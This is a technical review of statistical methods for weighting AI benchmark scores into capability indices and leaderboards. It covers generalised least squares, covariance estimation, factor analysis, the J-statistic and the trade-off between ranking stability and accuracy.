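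Epoch AI treats shared variation as ability in some of its indices and as error in another. It publishes the general Epoch Capabilities Index and separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model might score 160 on the mathematics index and 155 on the general one, which means that its mathematics results are typical of a model with a general score of 160. The mathematics benchmarks also count towards the general index. The extra five points are therefore ability in the mathematics index, but in the general index they are a departure from what the model's general capability predicts.

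Both readings are defensible. A general index would be little use for comparing models if a developer could raise a model's score by excelling at whichever skill had the most benchmarks. But a company choosing a model to write software has good reason to care about the coding surplus, and Epoch AI notes that highly specialised models may get low general scores despite being very capable in their own domain.

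### A second dimension in the scores

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for structure beyond general capability. It applies principal component analysis to scores on benchmarks created since 2023, for models with at least eight scores, after filling in each missing score using the five most similar models. The first component accounts for about half of the variance and gives positive weight to all the benchmarks, so it resembles general capability.

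The second component is high for models that do well on tasks such as office work and operating a computer, and low for those that do well on video and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. Compared with components from random data, the second component was only "borderline significant".

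If an evaluator treats this dimension as error in a general index, GLS largely cancels it. Suppose an index has two benchmarks for office and computer tasks and one for video. Each score has an independent error with a variance of 1, and the second dimension adds another 1 to each variance, raising the first two scores whenever it lowers the third. GLS gives the video benchmark a weight of 0.45 and the others 0.27 each. A model that gains three points on each of the first two benchmarks and loses three on video rises by one point under equal weights, but by only 0.27 under GLS. This smaller rise is sensible if the pattern is a quirk of the test formats, but if Anthropic deliberately trained its models for office and computer tasks, the index leaves out most of a real achievement.

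Epoch AI offers two possible explanations for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on apparently unrelated tasks, and developers can raise only that ability. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, which rise together because developers invest in all of them. The first component would look much the same in either case. Epoch AI sees the second component as weak evidence for the contingent world. It suggests testing models on an unusual skill, using a benchmark they have not seen in training, to see whether scores still follow general capability.

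The distinction matters for GLS because, in a contingent world, general capability summarises what developers have chosen to work on. If they changed their priorities, the correlations would change, and so would any weights calculated from them.

### Separating capability from model size

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tries to separate capability from both measurement error and model size, using the scores of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 subtasks of BBH. The average rank correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns removed the variation predictable from the number of parameters.

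Kearns starts with factor analysis, which explains each score as a weighted sum of a few abilities plus an error term, which principal component analysis lacks. The errors on different subtasks are assumed to be independent, so all shared variation counts as ability. A standard factor analysis gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the shared variance. Model size predicted 47% of the variation in this factor, and Kearns concludes that the apparent general ability is best explained as a proxy for size.

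Kearns's alternative lets size influence each ability and also transforms the scores to allow for S-shaped curves. No factor dominates in this version, and the three largest account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. The transformation alone gave almost the same result (41%, 37% and 14%), so adjusting for size did little to break up the dominant factor, although it did improve two measures that balance fit against complexity. When Kearns used the estimated abilities to predict the highest scores on a subtask left out of the fit, the average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a method based on principal components, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637).

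The correlation of 0.48 can't be used as an error correlation, because two models of the same size can differ greatly in ability. Whether to remove variation due to size depends on how the scores will be used. A user choosing between models does not care whether a model is good because it is large, but a researcher comparing training methods may want to know which works best at a given size.

### Inverting the wrong covariance matrix

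An evaluator who lacks an estimate of Σ may be tempted to invert the score covariance matrix S instead, as Anderson's index does with outcomes. This can count the better benchmark against a model. The reason lies in the loadings, which the additive model sets to 1 for every benchmark. A benchmark's loading is the number of points its expected score rises when capability rises by one unit:

y_b = d_b + a_b c + e_b

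If capability has variance φ and is uncorrelated with the errors, the score covariance is

S = φaa′ + Σ

where a is the column of loadings.

Suppose two benchmarks have loadings of 1.2 and 0.8, the capability variance is 1, and the errors are independent with a variance of 0.2 each. The scores' covariance matrix S then has variances of 1.64 and 0.84 and a covariance of 0.96. The weights, given by S⁻¹1, are proportional to 0.84 − 0.96 = −0.12 and 1.64 − 0.96 = 0.68. Rescaled to sum to 1, they are −0.21 and 1.21. If two models tie on the benchmark with the lower loading, the one that scores higher on the other, more informative benchmark gets a lower combined score.

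With the correct loadings, GLS weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹a, in the ratio 0.6 to 0.4. The table shows the error variance after rescaling each combination so that it rises by one point per unit of capability.

| Method | Weight on loading 1.2 | Weight on loading 0.8 | Error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLS with correct loadings | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.096 |
| Equal weights | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.100 |
| Benchmark with loading 1.2 only | 1 | 0 | 0.139 |
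| Benchmark with loading 0.8 only | 0 | 1 | 0.313 |
| Inverse score covariance | −0.21 | 1.21 | 0.596 |

Weighting by the inverse of the score covariance does worse than using either benchmark alone. These weights minimise the variance of the combined score, including the variance that comes from the differences in capability the index is meant to show. The benchmark with the higher loading spreads models further apart, and the formula treats that spread as noise.

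Standardising the scores first does not solve the problem. Suppose three standardised benchmarks have correlations with capability of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and independent errors. GLS with the correct loadings gives them 60%, 28% and 12% of the weight. Weighting by the inverse of their correlation matrix gives them 25%, 34% and 42%, so the benchmark most correlated with capability gets the least weight.

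S and Σ give the same weights in the additive model because its loadings are all equal. Let a be the common loading and w the GLS weights, so that 1′w = 1 and Σw = λ1. Then

Sw = φa²1(1′w) + Σw = (φa² + λ)1

All the entries of Sw are equal, so w also satisfies the minimum-variance condition for S. When S is invertible, only one set of weights summing to one satisfies that condition, so the two rules give the same weights. With unequal loadings, the first term becomes φa(a′w), where a is the column of loadings. Its entries are not all equal unless a′w is zero, in which case the combined score would not respond to capability.

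Using S in place of Σ does not change the relative weights if the evaluator knows the loadings a. Multiplying Σ⁻¹a by S gives (1 + φa′Σ⁻¹a)a, so S⁻¹a is proportional to Σ⁻¹a, and both matrices give weights in the ratio 0.6 to 0.4. Combining S with a column of ones is a mistake when the loadings differ.

To estimate the loadings, however, an evaluator must decide which shared variation is capability. Suppose they fit a single ability with independent errors to two coding benchmarks and one mathematics benchmark, using Epoch AI's figures of 0.79 for the correlation between the coding benchmarks and 0.68 for the correlation of each with mathematics. The fit reproduces all three correlations exactly, with loadings of 0.89 for coding and 0.77 for mathematics. GLS then gives mathematics 18% of the weight, compared with 40% when the extra correlation between the coding benchmarks counted as error.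 The weight falls because the agreement between the coding benchmarks now makes them look like better measures of general capability.

### Each weighting matrix has its own estimand

Andrews, Chen and Tecchio (2026), in *The purpose of an estimator is what it does*, study this problem in economics. They consider over-identified models, which have more equations than unknowns. A benchmark index is over-identified because each adjusted score gives a separate estimate of the same capability.

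The choice of weights affects only precision if the additive model is right, but if the model is wrong, it also changes what the index estimates. An index with fixed weights w then estimates w′μ, where μ is the column of expected adjusted scores. Suppose a model has an expected score of 70 on each of two coding benchmarks and 60 on a mathematics benchmark. With unlimited testing, equal weights would give 66.7, and weights of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40 would give 66. These are different quantities, not more and less precise estimates of the same one. Andrews and colleagues conclude that efficient weights no longer have a special status when the model is wrong.

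An index-maker could instead first choose a target, such as half coding and half mathematics. Let t contain each benchmark's share of that target. If the expected scores μ can take any values, an estimate w′y is unbiased for t′μ only if w equals t. When the table is complete, the error covariance then does not affect the weights, although it still determines the error bars. GLS can improve precision only by assuming a relationship between the expected scores, such as the additive model's assumption that they are equal after adjustment.

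*Efficient GMM and Weighting Matrix under Misspecification* (Kang, 2026) also holds the target fixed before comparing precision. Kang derives a lower limit on the variance for each weighting matrix's estimand within a broad class of estimators, but does not try to choose a best matrix, because a precise estimate of one quantity is not necessarily better than a noisier estimate of another. Reaching the limit would require knowing how far the statistical model departs from the truth, which for a benchmark index means knowing the real gaps between an AI model's expected scores.

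Estimating the weights causes a further problem when the statistical model is wrong. If an AI model's expected scores on two benchmarks differ by six points, and the estimated weight on one of them has a standard error of 0.1, uncertainty in the weight alone adds 0.6 points to the standard error of the combined score. The usual formulas, including the sandwich formula with W treated as fixed, omit this contribution. Andrews and colleagues recommend standard errors that remain valid when the statistical model is wrong, and note that resampling the data often provides them.

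### How far re-weighting can move a result

Andrews and colleagues also show how much an analyst can change a result by choosing the weights. The answer depends on the J-statistic, which economists normally use to test whether a model fits. For a single capability with known Σ, it is

J = (y − ĉ1)′ Σ⁻¹ (y − ĉ1)

where y holds the adjusted scores and ĉ is the GLS estimate. J is large when the scores disagree by more than their errors would explain. If the additive model is right and the errors are normally distributed, its average is the number of benchmarks minus one.

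Let σ be the standard error of the GLS estimate. Suppose an analyst accepts any weights that raise the variance by at most a fraction x. The estimates within reach are exactly those in the interval

ĉ ± σ√(xJ)

This follows from the earlier result that weights w + δ, where the entries of δ sum to zero, have variance σ² + δ′Σδ. Replacing w with these weights shifts the estimate by δ′(y − ĉ1). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of this shift is at most √(δ′Σδ) × √J, and the first factor is at most σ√x. The limit can be reached by choosing δ proportional to Σ⁻¹(y − ĉ1), whose entries sum to zero as required.

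The same formula applies to the difference between two models. In the example with near-duplicates A and B and an independent benchmark C, one model scored 70, 70 and 52 and the other scored 66, 66 and 59. If error standard deviations are 3 points and errors are independent between the models, GLS puts the first model 1.4 points behind, with a standard error of 3.0. J is 3.4, which is not unusual for three benchmarks (p = 0.18). Yet an analyst willing to accept 10% more variance could choose weights that give anything from a deficit of 3.1 points to a lead of 0.4. Equal weights raise the variance by 9.5% and give a lead of 0.3, the largest that any weights could produce at that variance.

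If the variance is not limited, an analyst can choose weights that put the result about √J standard errors or more from any hypothesised value. An analyst who chooses the weights after seeing the scores could therefore reject any hypothesised value at the 5% level if √J is above 1.96. J tends to grow with the number of benchmarks, while this threshold stays fixed. With 38 benchmarks, J averages 37 even if the additive model is exactly right. Accepting 10% more variance would then typically let the analyst move a model's result by about 1.9 standard errors in either direction.

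Some of these results require large negative weights, so forbidding negative weights helps. In the example, unrestricted weights could bring the first model's lead close to 1.86 standard errors, but nonnegative weights could raise it to at most 0.97. Publishing the weights before the scores come in would prevent this kind of manipulation more completely.

J measures disagreement among the scores relative to the errors the evaluator has chosen to count, so a small J does not show that a set of weights has the right target. An evaluator who counts differences in coding ability as error makes Σ larger, which lowers J without changing the scores.

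### What economists do in practice

Andrews and colleagues surveyed articles in the *American Economic Review* from 2020 to 2024 that used the generalised method of moments (a family of estimators that includes GLS) or related methods. Of 36 articles, 22 had over-identified models, and 14 of those reported no results with efficient weights. As alternatives to efficient weights, seven articles used weights the researchers chose themselves, six used the identity matrix and four used only the inverse variances.

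The small-sample bias that Altonji and Segal found explains some of these choices. Other researchers chose weights to make the model fit best where it mattered most for their question. One article on breast cancer screening gave more weight to data near age 40, where screening rates change abruptly. Andrews and colleagues consider such choices reasonable but want researchers to explain what the choices imply for the estimand.

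Choosing the identity matrix does not avoid the decision, because the result depends on the units. Measuring an outcome in dollars gives it far more influence than measuring it in thousands of dollars. Similarly, averaging raw benchmark scores gives more influence to benchmarks where models' scores vary more, and standardising the scores removes this effect.

Only three of the 22 articles reported a J-statistic or the corresponding test. Andrews and colleagues could calculate it for another three. Of these six articles, the test rejected the model at the 5% level in only one, but √J exceeded 1.96 for at least one version of the model in three. A model can therefore pass the usual test and still let a determined analyst reject any hypothesis. AI leaderboards could report J for each close comparison if a credible Σ were available.

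### Setting weights from stated priorities

Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, derive weights from what a benchmark is for. They treat the published score as a target that a developer trains towards, so the weights influence which abilities the developer improves. The benchmark's designer wants the weights that do the most good after subtracting the cost of training and the cost of the risk that the developer bears. These weights are

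v = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mu

where u is the value to society of a one-point gain on each item, and r is the developer's aversion to risk. M_jk is how much the expected score on item j rises when the weight on item k rises by one. Σ here is the covariance of the noise in the scores for a given amount of training effort, including random variation between training runs. For a single item with improvability x and noise variance s, the weight is xu/(x + rs), so noise reduces the weight more when the item is hard to improve.

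Without noise or risk aversion, v equals u, and each item's weight is its value. Correlated noise affects the weights only by making the developer's reward riskier. Suppose that the near-duplicates A and B and the independent benchmark C all have equal value and a noise variance of 1, that r is 1, and that training for one does not affect the others. After rescaling, the weights are 0.29, 0.29 and 0.42, the same as under Lau's method with a bias limit of 1.

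But if training for A also improves B, M has off-diagonal entries too. When M equals Σ, the formula reduces to u/(1 + r), and the three benchmarks get equal weights despite the correlation of 0.9. A designer who thinks a second copy of A adds nothing of value would have to express this in u, for instance by giving A and B half a unit each. The weights would then be 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5.

Haupt and colleagues rank items from OLMES, a collection of older text benchmarks, separately by value, improvability and noise, but they do not calculate v for real benchmarks. To measure value, they used a survey of 1,500 workers about which tasks they would like AI to take over or assist with, and had a language model match test items to types of work. In a sample of 317 items, each of the 52 mathematics items scored lower than at least one general-knowledge item on both kinds of preference. That ranking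 depends on whose priorities are counted, and they acknowledge that their measure leaves out consumers, students and scientific users.

They estimated improvability from a set of four-billion-parameter models with different amounts of training. Fine-tuning on example answers was the cheapest way to improve performance for half of the items, reinforcement learning for 35%, and more initial training on text for 14%. Equal weights may therefore encourage developers to concentrate on abilities that fine-tuning improves cheaply.

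To measure noise, Haupt and colleagues compared eight training runs of a 410-million-parameter model that differed only in their random seeds. HellaSwag items were about three times as noisy as MMLU items after allowing for difficulty. Both sets of models are far smaller than current leading systems, so the rankings may not carry over. The study measured the variance of each item but not the covariances between items, so the off-diagonal entries of Σ remain unknown even where the designer's priorities are explicit.

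## Whether a more stable ranking is a more accurate one

A stability test may not reveal that an evaluator has chosen the wrong weights for their target. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) gave 100 imaginary models random scores on one task and copied the task 100 times. The resulting ranking was meaningless, but it was the most stable one they studied. In *The General Stability of Ranking*, Chen and Jagadish (2026) treat stability as a check on a ranking already chosen, and warn that the most stable ranking is not necessarily the most appropriate one.

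### The probability of ordering two models correctly

Let δ hold the true gaps between models X and Y, with one entry per benchmark, positive where X is better. Let t hold each benchmark's share of the declared target, so that X is better on the target if t′δ is positive. A method with weights w puts X first if the weighted gap between the observed scores is positive. With normally distributed errors, the probability of this is

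P(X first) = Φ(w′δ / s), with s = √(w′Σ_d w)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Σ_d is the covariance matrix of the errors in the score differences. If the two models' errors are independent and have the same covariance matrix, Σ_d is 2Σ.

When X is better on the target, Φ(w′δ/s) is the probability that the method gives the correct order. The share of resamplings that give the method's more common order is Φ(|w′δ|/s), which depends on the size of the weighted gap w′δ but not its sign. A large gap in the wrong direction therefore makes a ranking as stable as an equally large gap in the right direction.

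In the additive model, all entries of δ are equal, so a smaller standard error s always helps. When the entries differ, weights that reduce s may also shrink w′δ or reverse its sign.

Suppose the declared target is the equal-weight mean of a large benchmark and a small one. Each model's score has a standard error of 0.4 points on the large benchmark and 1.2 on the small one, and all errors are independent. Model X leads model Y by 3 points on the small benchmark and trails it by 1.5 on the large one, so X is 0.75 points better on the target.

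| Weights (large, small) | Weighted gap | Standard error of the gap | X first | Y first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (0.5, 0.5) | +0.75 | 0.89 | 80% | 20% |
| Inverse variance (0.9, 0.1) | −1.05 | 0.54 | 3% | 97% |

The inverse-variance ranking is more stable, but it is wrong for this target. The gap changes sign once the large benchmark has more than two thirds of the weight. More testing does not correct the ranking. With four times as many items on both benchmarks, equal weights would put X first in 95% of resamplings, and inverse-variance weights would put Y first in nearly all of them. Pairing has a similar effect. If the two models' errors correlate at 0.5, as Wang found to be typical, equal weights put X first in 88% of resamplings, and inverse-variance weights put Y first in 99.7%.

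If X instead led by 0.75 points on both benchmarks, it would rank first in 92% of resamplings with inverse-variance weights and in 80% with equal weights. The standard errors are the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from them which weights are better for the target.

Full GLS carries the same risk, even when Σ is exactly right. If the errors on the two benchmarks correlate at 0.5, GLS gives the large benchmark a weight of 1.07 and the small one −0.07. X's lead on the small benchmark then lowers its combined score relative to Y's, and Y comes first in more than 99.9% of resamplings, whereas with equal weights X still comes first in 77%.

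### When precision stops helping

The same trade-off applies to a whole leaderboard. Suppose each model's expected score, after adjustment for difficulty, is its general capability plus a separate strength on each benchmark. Capability has variance φ, and the strengths are independent with standard deviation τ. If the target is the equal-weight mean of n benchmarks, the squared correlation between the combined score and the target is

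ρ² = (φ + τ²/n) / (φ + τ²w′w + w′Σw)

for weights that sum to one. With normal distributions, the share of model pairs in the correct order is 1 − arccos(ρ)/π, which rises with ρ. The numerator does not depend on the weights, so the best weights minimise w′(Σ + τ²I)w. GLS minimises only w′Σw, while the extra term penalises uneven weights. This is Lau's correction for possible bias, with τ in place of the limit B.

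For the large and small benchmarks with independent errors, equal weights order more pairs correctly than inverse-variance weights once τ exceeds about 0.9 points. The table assumes that capability has a standard deviation of 10 points. Its third column gives the share of pairs ordered the same way in two independent draws of test items.

| τ | Weights | Same order in two draws | Correct order for the target |
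|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Equal | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| 0.5 | Inverse variance | 98.3% | 98.5% |
| 3 | Equal | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| 3 | Inverse variance | 98.4% | 94.6% |

When τ is 0.5, inverse-variance weights improve stability by about one percentage point and accuracy by half a point. When τ is 3, they also improve stability by about one point but reduce accuracy by more than three. An evaluator who measured only stability could not tell whether the weights had improved accuracy or reduced it.

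Real strengths probably vary by more than 0.9 points. In the rough calculation from Epoch AI's correlations, 21% of the variance in scores was specific to each benchmark. If scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 15 points, the specific part has a standard deviation of about 7 points. Some of that is error, but item sampling contributes little on a benchmark with thousands of questions. Even with τ at 3, the best weights in the example are 0.53 and 0.47, so there is little reason to depart from equal weights.

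In educational testing, Kane and Case (2004) considered how to combine two tests, such as an essay and a multiple-choice paper, when each counts for a fixed share of the target. Giving extra weight to the more reliable test makes the combined score a better measure of the target up to a point, but too much makes it worse. *On the relationship between maximal reliability and maximal validity of linear composites* finds that the same weights maximise both reliability and validity only for congeneric tests, which measure a single ability but may differ in scale and error variance.

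In *The Most Reliable Composite Score*, Lord and Woodbury (1955) fixed the target in advance, then worked out how much testing time and weight each test should get. Evaluators of AI models can likewise add test items where they are most needed. In the example, the small benchmark supplies 90% of the error variance under equal weights. Quadrupling its items would leave the target unchanged and reduce the standard error of the gap to 0.51, lower than inverse-variance weights achieve. X would then come first in 93% of resamplings.

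### Which changes each method can withstand

Different kinds of stability can favour different rankings. Chen and Jagadish measure a ranking's stability by the share of all possible nonnegative weightings that produce it. In the example, X comes first for about 70% of weightings and Y for 30%. The order with X first is more stable under re-weighting, but the inverse-variance order, with Y first, is more stable under resampling. Chen and Jagadish also define a more general measure that gives partial credit, e^(−d), to a ranking at distance d from the chosen one. The user can define distance so that a swap near the bottom matters less than a change of leader.

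The table compares four ways of setting weights when every model has a score on every benchmark.

| Change | Equal weights | Inverse-variance weights | GLS | Weights that limit overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled items | No special protection | Lower error variance if errors are independent | Lowest error variance if Σ is right | Little change |
| Repeated benchmark | The benchmark counts twice | The benchmark counts about twice | No effect if the correlation is right | Small effect |
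| Dropped benchmark | Moderate effect | Large effect if it was very precise | Small for a near-duplicate, large for a unique benchmark | Like GLS, but weaker |
| New model | No effect | No effect if the variances stay fixed | No effect if Σ stays fixed | No effect |
| Re-estimated covariance | No effect | Depends on the variances only | Largest effect | No effect |

A model that scores 70 on each of the near-duplicate benchmarks A and B and 52 on the independent benchmark C gets 64.0 with equal weights and 61.2 with GLS. Dropping B lowers the equal-weight score by 3 points but the GLS score by only 0.2, because nearly all of B's weight moves to A. Dropping C raises the equal-weight score by 6 points and the GLS score by 8.8, because GLS gives C more weight as the only benchmark unlike the others.

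Similarity weights mostly protect against repeated benchmarks, and in *Balance of Benchmarks* this protection brought no gain in accuracy on held-out benchmarks.

Evaluators also have to decide which part of a ranking should stay stable, because a leaderboard can keep the same top model while the order below it changes a great deal. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) uses separate measures for the top position, the whole order and the confidence intervals.

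### The trade-off between diversity and stability

Zhang and Hardt found that benchmark collections with more diverse tasks had less stable rankings. They measured diversity by how much the rankings of models differed from task to task, on a scale from 0 to 1. For leaderboards that average scores, they tested stability by adding random labels to tasks. This pulls all models' scores on a task towards the same value, which affects the ranking in the same way as giving the task less weight. They then searched for the combination of changes that reversed the order of the most pairs of models.

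Diversity correlated at 0.96 with the share of pairs that re-weighting could reverse. On an early version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, diversity was 0.82 and re-weighting could reverse 54% of pairs. On GLUE, an older collection of language tasks, the figures were 0.16 and 11%. Even when no task on the Open LLM Leaderboard could lose more than half its labels, re-weighting reversed 13% of pairs and moved one model about 45 places in a list of 100.

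The trade-off follows partly from the definitions, since re-weighting tasks cannot change the order of two models that every task ranks the same way. Noise also counts as disagreement in the diversity measure, and purely random scores had the highest diversity of all. Making a leaderboard's tasks less noisy could therefore lower its measured diversity, even if they still covered the same abilities. The study does not show that every gain in stability narrows what a leaderboard measures.

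Zhang and Hardt used a different test for leaderboards based on win rates. A win rate is how often a model beats another model on a task, so it can change when the list of models changes. The test started with the top fifth of models and added lower-ranked ones, which could change the order at the top. The correlation between diversity and the share of pairs reversed was weaker here, at 0.61. Adding models does not reorder the existing ones under a weighted average with fixed weights when all scores are present, but it can under feasible GLS if each new model leads to a new estimate of Σ.

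In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found many such reversals when they ranked models by their average position on accuracy, speed and length of output. On a high-school world history test, adding Llama 2 to a list of 15 models reversed the order of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5. Adding one model could cause such a reversal in 44 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

Gordienko and colleagues also identified conditions that rule out such reversals if the ranking uses a majority vote between each pair of models. One condition is that the models can be arranged in a line so that each metric ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it on either side. This condition held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics they tested.

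Rankings based on wins have an advantage if developers train for particular tests. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) finds that the arithmetic mean is among the easiest rules to manipulate, because large gains on a few tasks can be enough to raise a model's rank. To raise a mean win rate, a developer has to overtake competitors on many tasks. The study assumes that training for some tasks never lowers a model's scores on the others, and in its tests the training raises the targeted scores to the maximum, so real manipulation would be harder. However, win rates discard the size of each lead. In the example with the large and small benchmarks, X and Y would tie at one win each, even though X is better on the declared target.

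### Does less noise lead to better decisions?

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether less noisy benchmarks help developers choose training data. Developers often train small models on several datasets and assume that the best dataset for a small model will also be best for a large one. Using models trained on 25 datasets, the study measured decision accuracy, the share of dataset pairs that rank in the same order for small models (60 million to 750 million parameters) as for models with a billion parameters.

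Noise was the standard deviation of a model's score across its last few checkpoints, the versions saved during training. Signal was the gap between the highest and lowest scores of different models. Both were measured relative to the average score. The ratio of signal to noise predicted a benchmark's decision accuracy well, with a correlation of 0.79, but neither did on its own. This agrees with the formula for correct ordering, which depends on the gap divided by its standard error.

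Heineman and colleagues then tried three ways of improving the ratio. One was averaging each model's scores over several checkpoints, which reduces noise without changing the items or their weights. For the average of 30 tasks, this raised decision accuracy from 68.9% to 71.3%, which is good evidence that reducing noise can improve decisions when the target stays fixed.

The other two methods can change the target. Keeping only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6%. But decision accuracy compares small and large models on the same test, in this case those 16 subjects, so the gain does not show that the subset predicts the full MMLU ranking better. Some of the discarded subjects were faulty, however. Ten of the 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their items were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

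The third method replaced accuracy with a measure of how well a model predicts the text of the correct answer. When the ranking of models with 150 million parameters was used to predict the ranking of models with a billion, this change raised decision accuracy on the 30-task average from 77.0% to 83.7%. On Minerva MATH, a set of mathematics problems, decision accuracy rose from 51% to 90%. Small models solve few of these problems, so the new measure detects differences that accuracy misses. But a model that assigns high probability to a correct answer does not necessarily produce it, so anyone publishing a ranking of problem-solving ability based on the new measure would still need to show that it agrees with accuracy.

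*Olmo 3 (2025)*, a report on a family of open models, describes how the models' developers applied these ideas. They replaced samples of 1,000 items with full test sets where they could, which reduces noise without changing what is being measured. They also removed CruxEval, a test of predicting the inputs and outputs of code, from their average because it was too noisy, although they thought it measured "a relevant and unique capability".

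Giving CruxEval zero weight is an extreme form of down-weighting noisy scores. It makes sense for developers comparing similar training runs, whose true differences are small and easily hidden by noise. Those developers can still check CruxEval separately. A public index that gave CruxEval zero weight would stop measuring the capability it tests.

None of these studies used covariances between benchmarks to set weights, so they do not show whether GLS would improve decisions further.

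### A test that would decide between the methods

A decisive test would have to measure stability and accuracy separately. *When Metrics Disagree* (2026) does this for methods that rank models by how well they fill in missing facts in databases. To measure stability, it adds random noise to the scores 1,000 times at each noise level and checks how well each method keeps its original ranking. To measure accuracy, it leaves out one dataset and checks how well the ranking from the others predicts the order of the models on that dataset, including the top model and the top three.

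For AI benchmarks, the test needs item-level scores from many unrelated models on many benchmarks. Heineman and colleagues released 200 million item-level results on 30 benchmarks, but many of their models differ only in training data or training time. The Open LLM Leaderboard covers more model families but only six benchmarks. A full test would probably need both collections or a new one.

The checkpoints could help estimate Σ. Near the end of training, a model's capability changes little from one checkpoint to the next, so most of the change in its scores is noise. The covariance of these score changes between benchmarks estimates part of Σ without needing residuals from a fitted capability. This estimate would miss errors that stay constant during training, such as those from a faulty grader.

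The researchers would first declare a target and delete duplicate items. They would then estimate the weights on one group of models and apply them, unchanged, to a second group that shares no model family with the first. Qian and colleagues checked their shortened benchmarks on three Qwen2.5 base models that they had not used to select items, and the models moved by only one place in the ranking on average. But they had used instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models to select the items, so the check is weak evidence about unrelated families.

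For each model in the second group, the researchers would draw two small, separate samples of items from every benchmark. They would measure stability by how closely the two resulting rankings agree, and accuracy by comparing the rankings with the declared target, calculated from all the remaining items. Leaked items or a faulty grader could affect both the samples and the remaining items, so the researchers would also need to predict rankings on benchmarks left out of the fit.

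The held-out benchmarks should come from different sources than the fitted ones, because a method could otherwise look accurate by reproducing an error that both sets share. Withholding whole families of related benchmarks, as *Balance of Benchmarks* did, reduces this risk. Every method should also handle missing scores the same way. In that study, changing how a common factor was fitted, including how missing scores were handled, raised the average correlation with held-out rankings from 0.652 to 0.815, far more than similarity weights did.

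The comparison should include equal weights, inverse-variance weights, overlap limits, and GLS with and without negative weights. Researchers should also vary the number of model families used to estimate Σ, since estimation error can cancel the gain from GLS. They should measure accuracy only on pairs whose order on the target is statistically clear. Yang and Chen found that nearly all the leads they tested between neighbouring models lacked support, which leaves many close pairs without a reliable order to compare with.

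If GLS made the ranking more stable but less accurate on the declared target, its weights would be favouring precise benchmarks over the intended mix of abilities. If it improved both stability and accuracy for unseen model families, the case for using it would be strong. If equal weights did just as well after near-duplicates were removed, an index-maker would not need Σ to rank models, although Σ would still affect the error bars.

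The test would also have to be large enough to detect a small gain. Suppose the additive model holds, with a standard deviation of 10 points for capability and 3 points for each benchmark's error. For the near-duplicates A and B and the independent benchmark C, GLS would raise the share of correctly ordered pairs only from 93.1% to 93.4%. With ten near-duplicates and one independent benchmark, the share would rise from 91.9% to 93.5%. Researchers should therefore start with a collection that has many near-duplicates, because if GLS does not improve accuracy there, it is unlikely to do so on a more balanced one.
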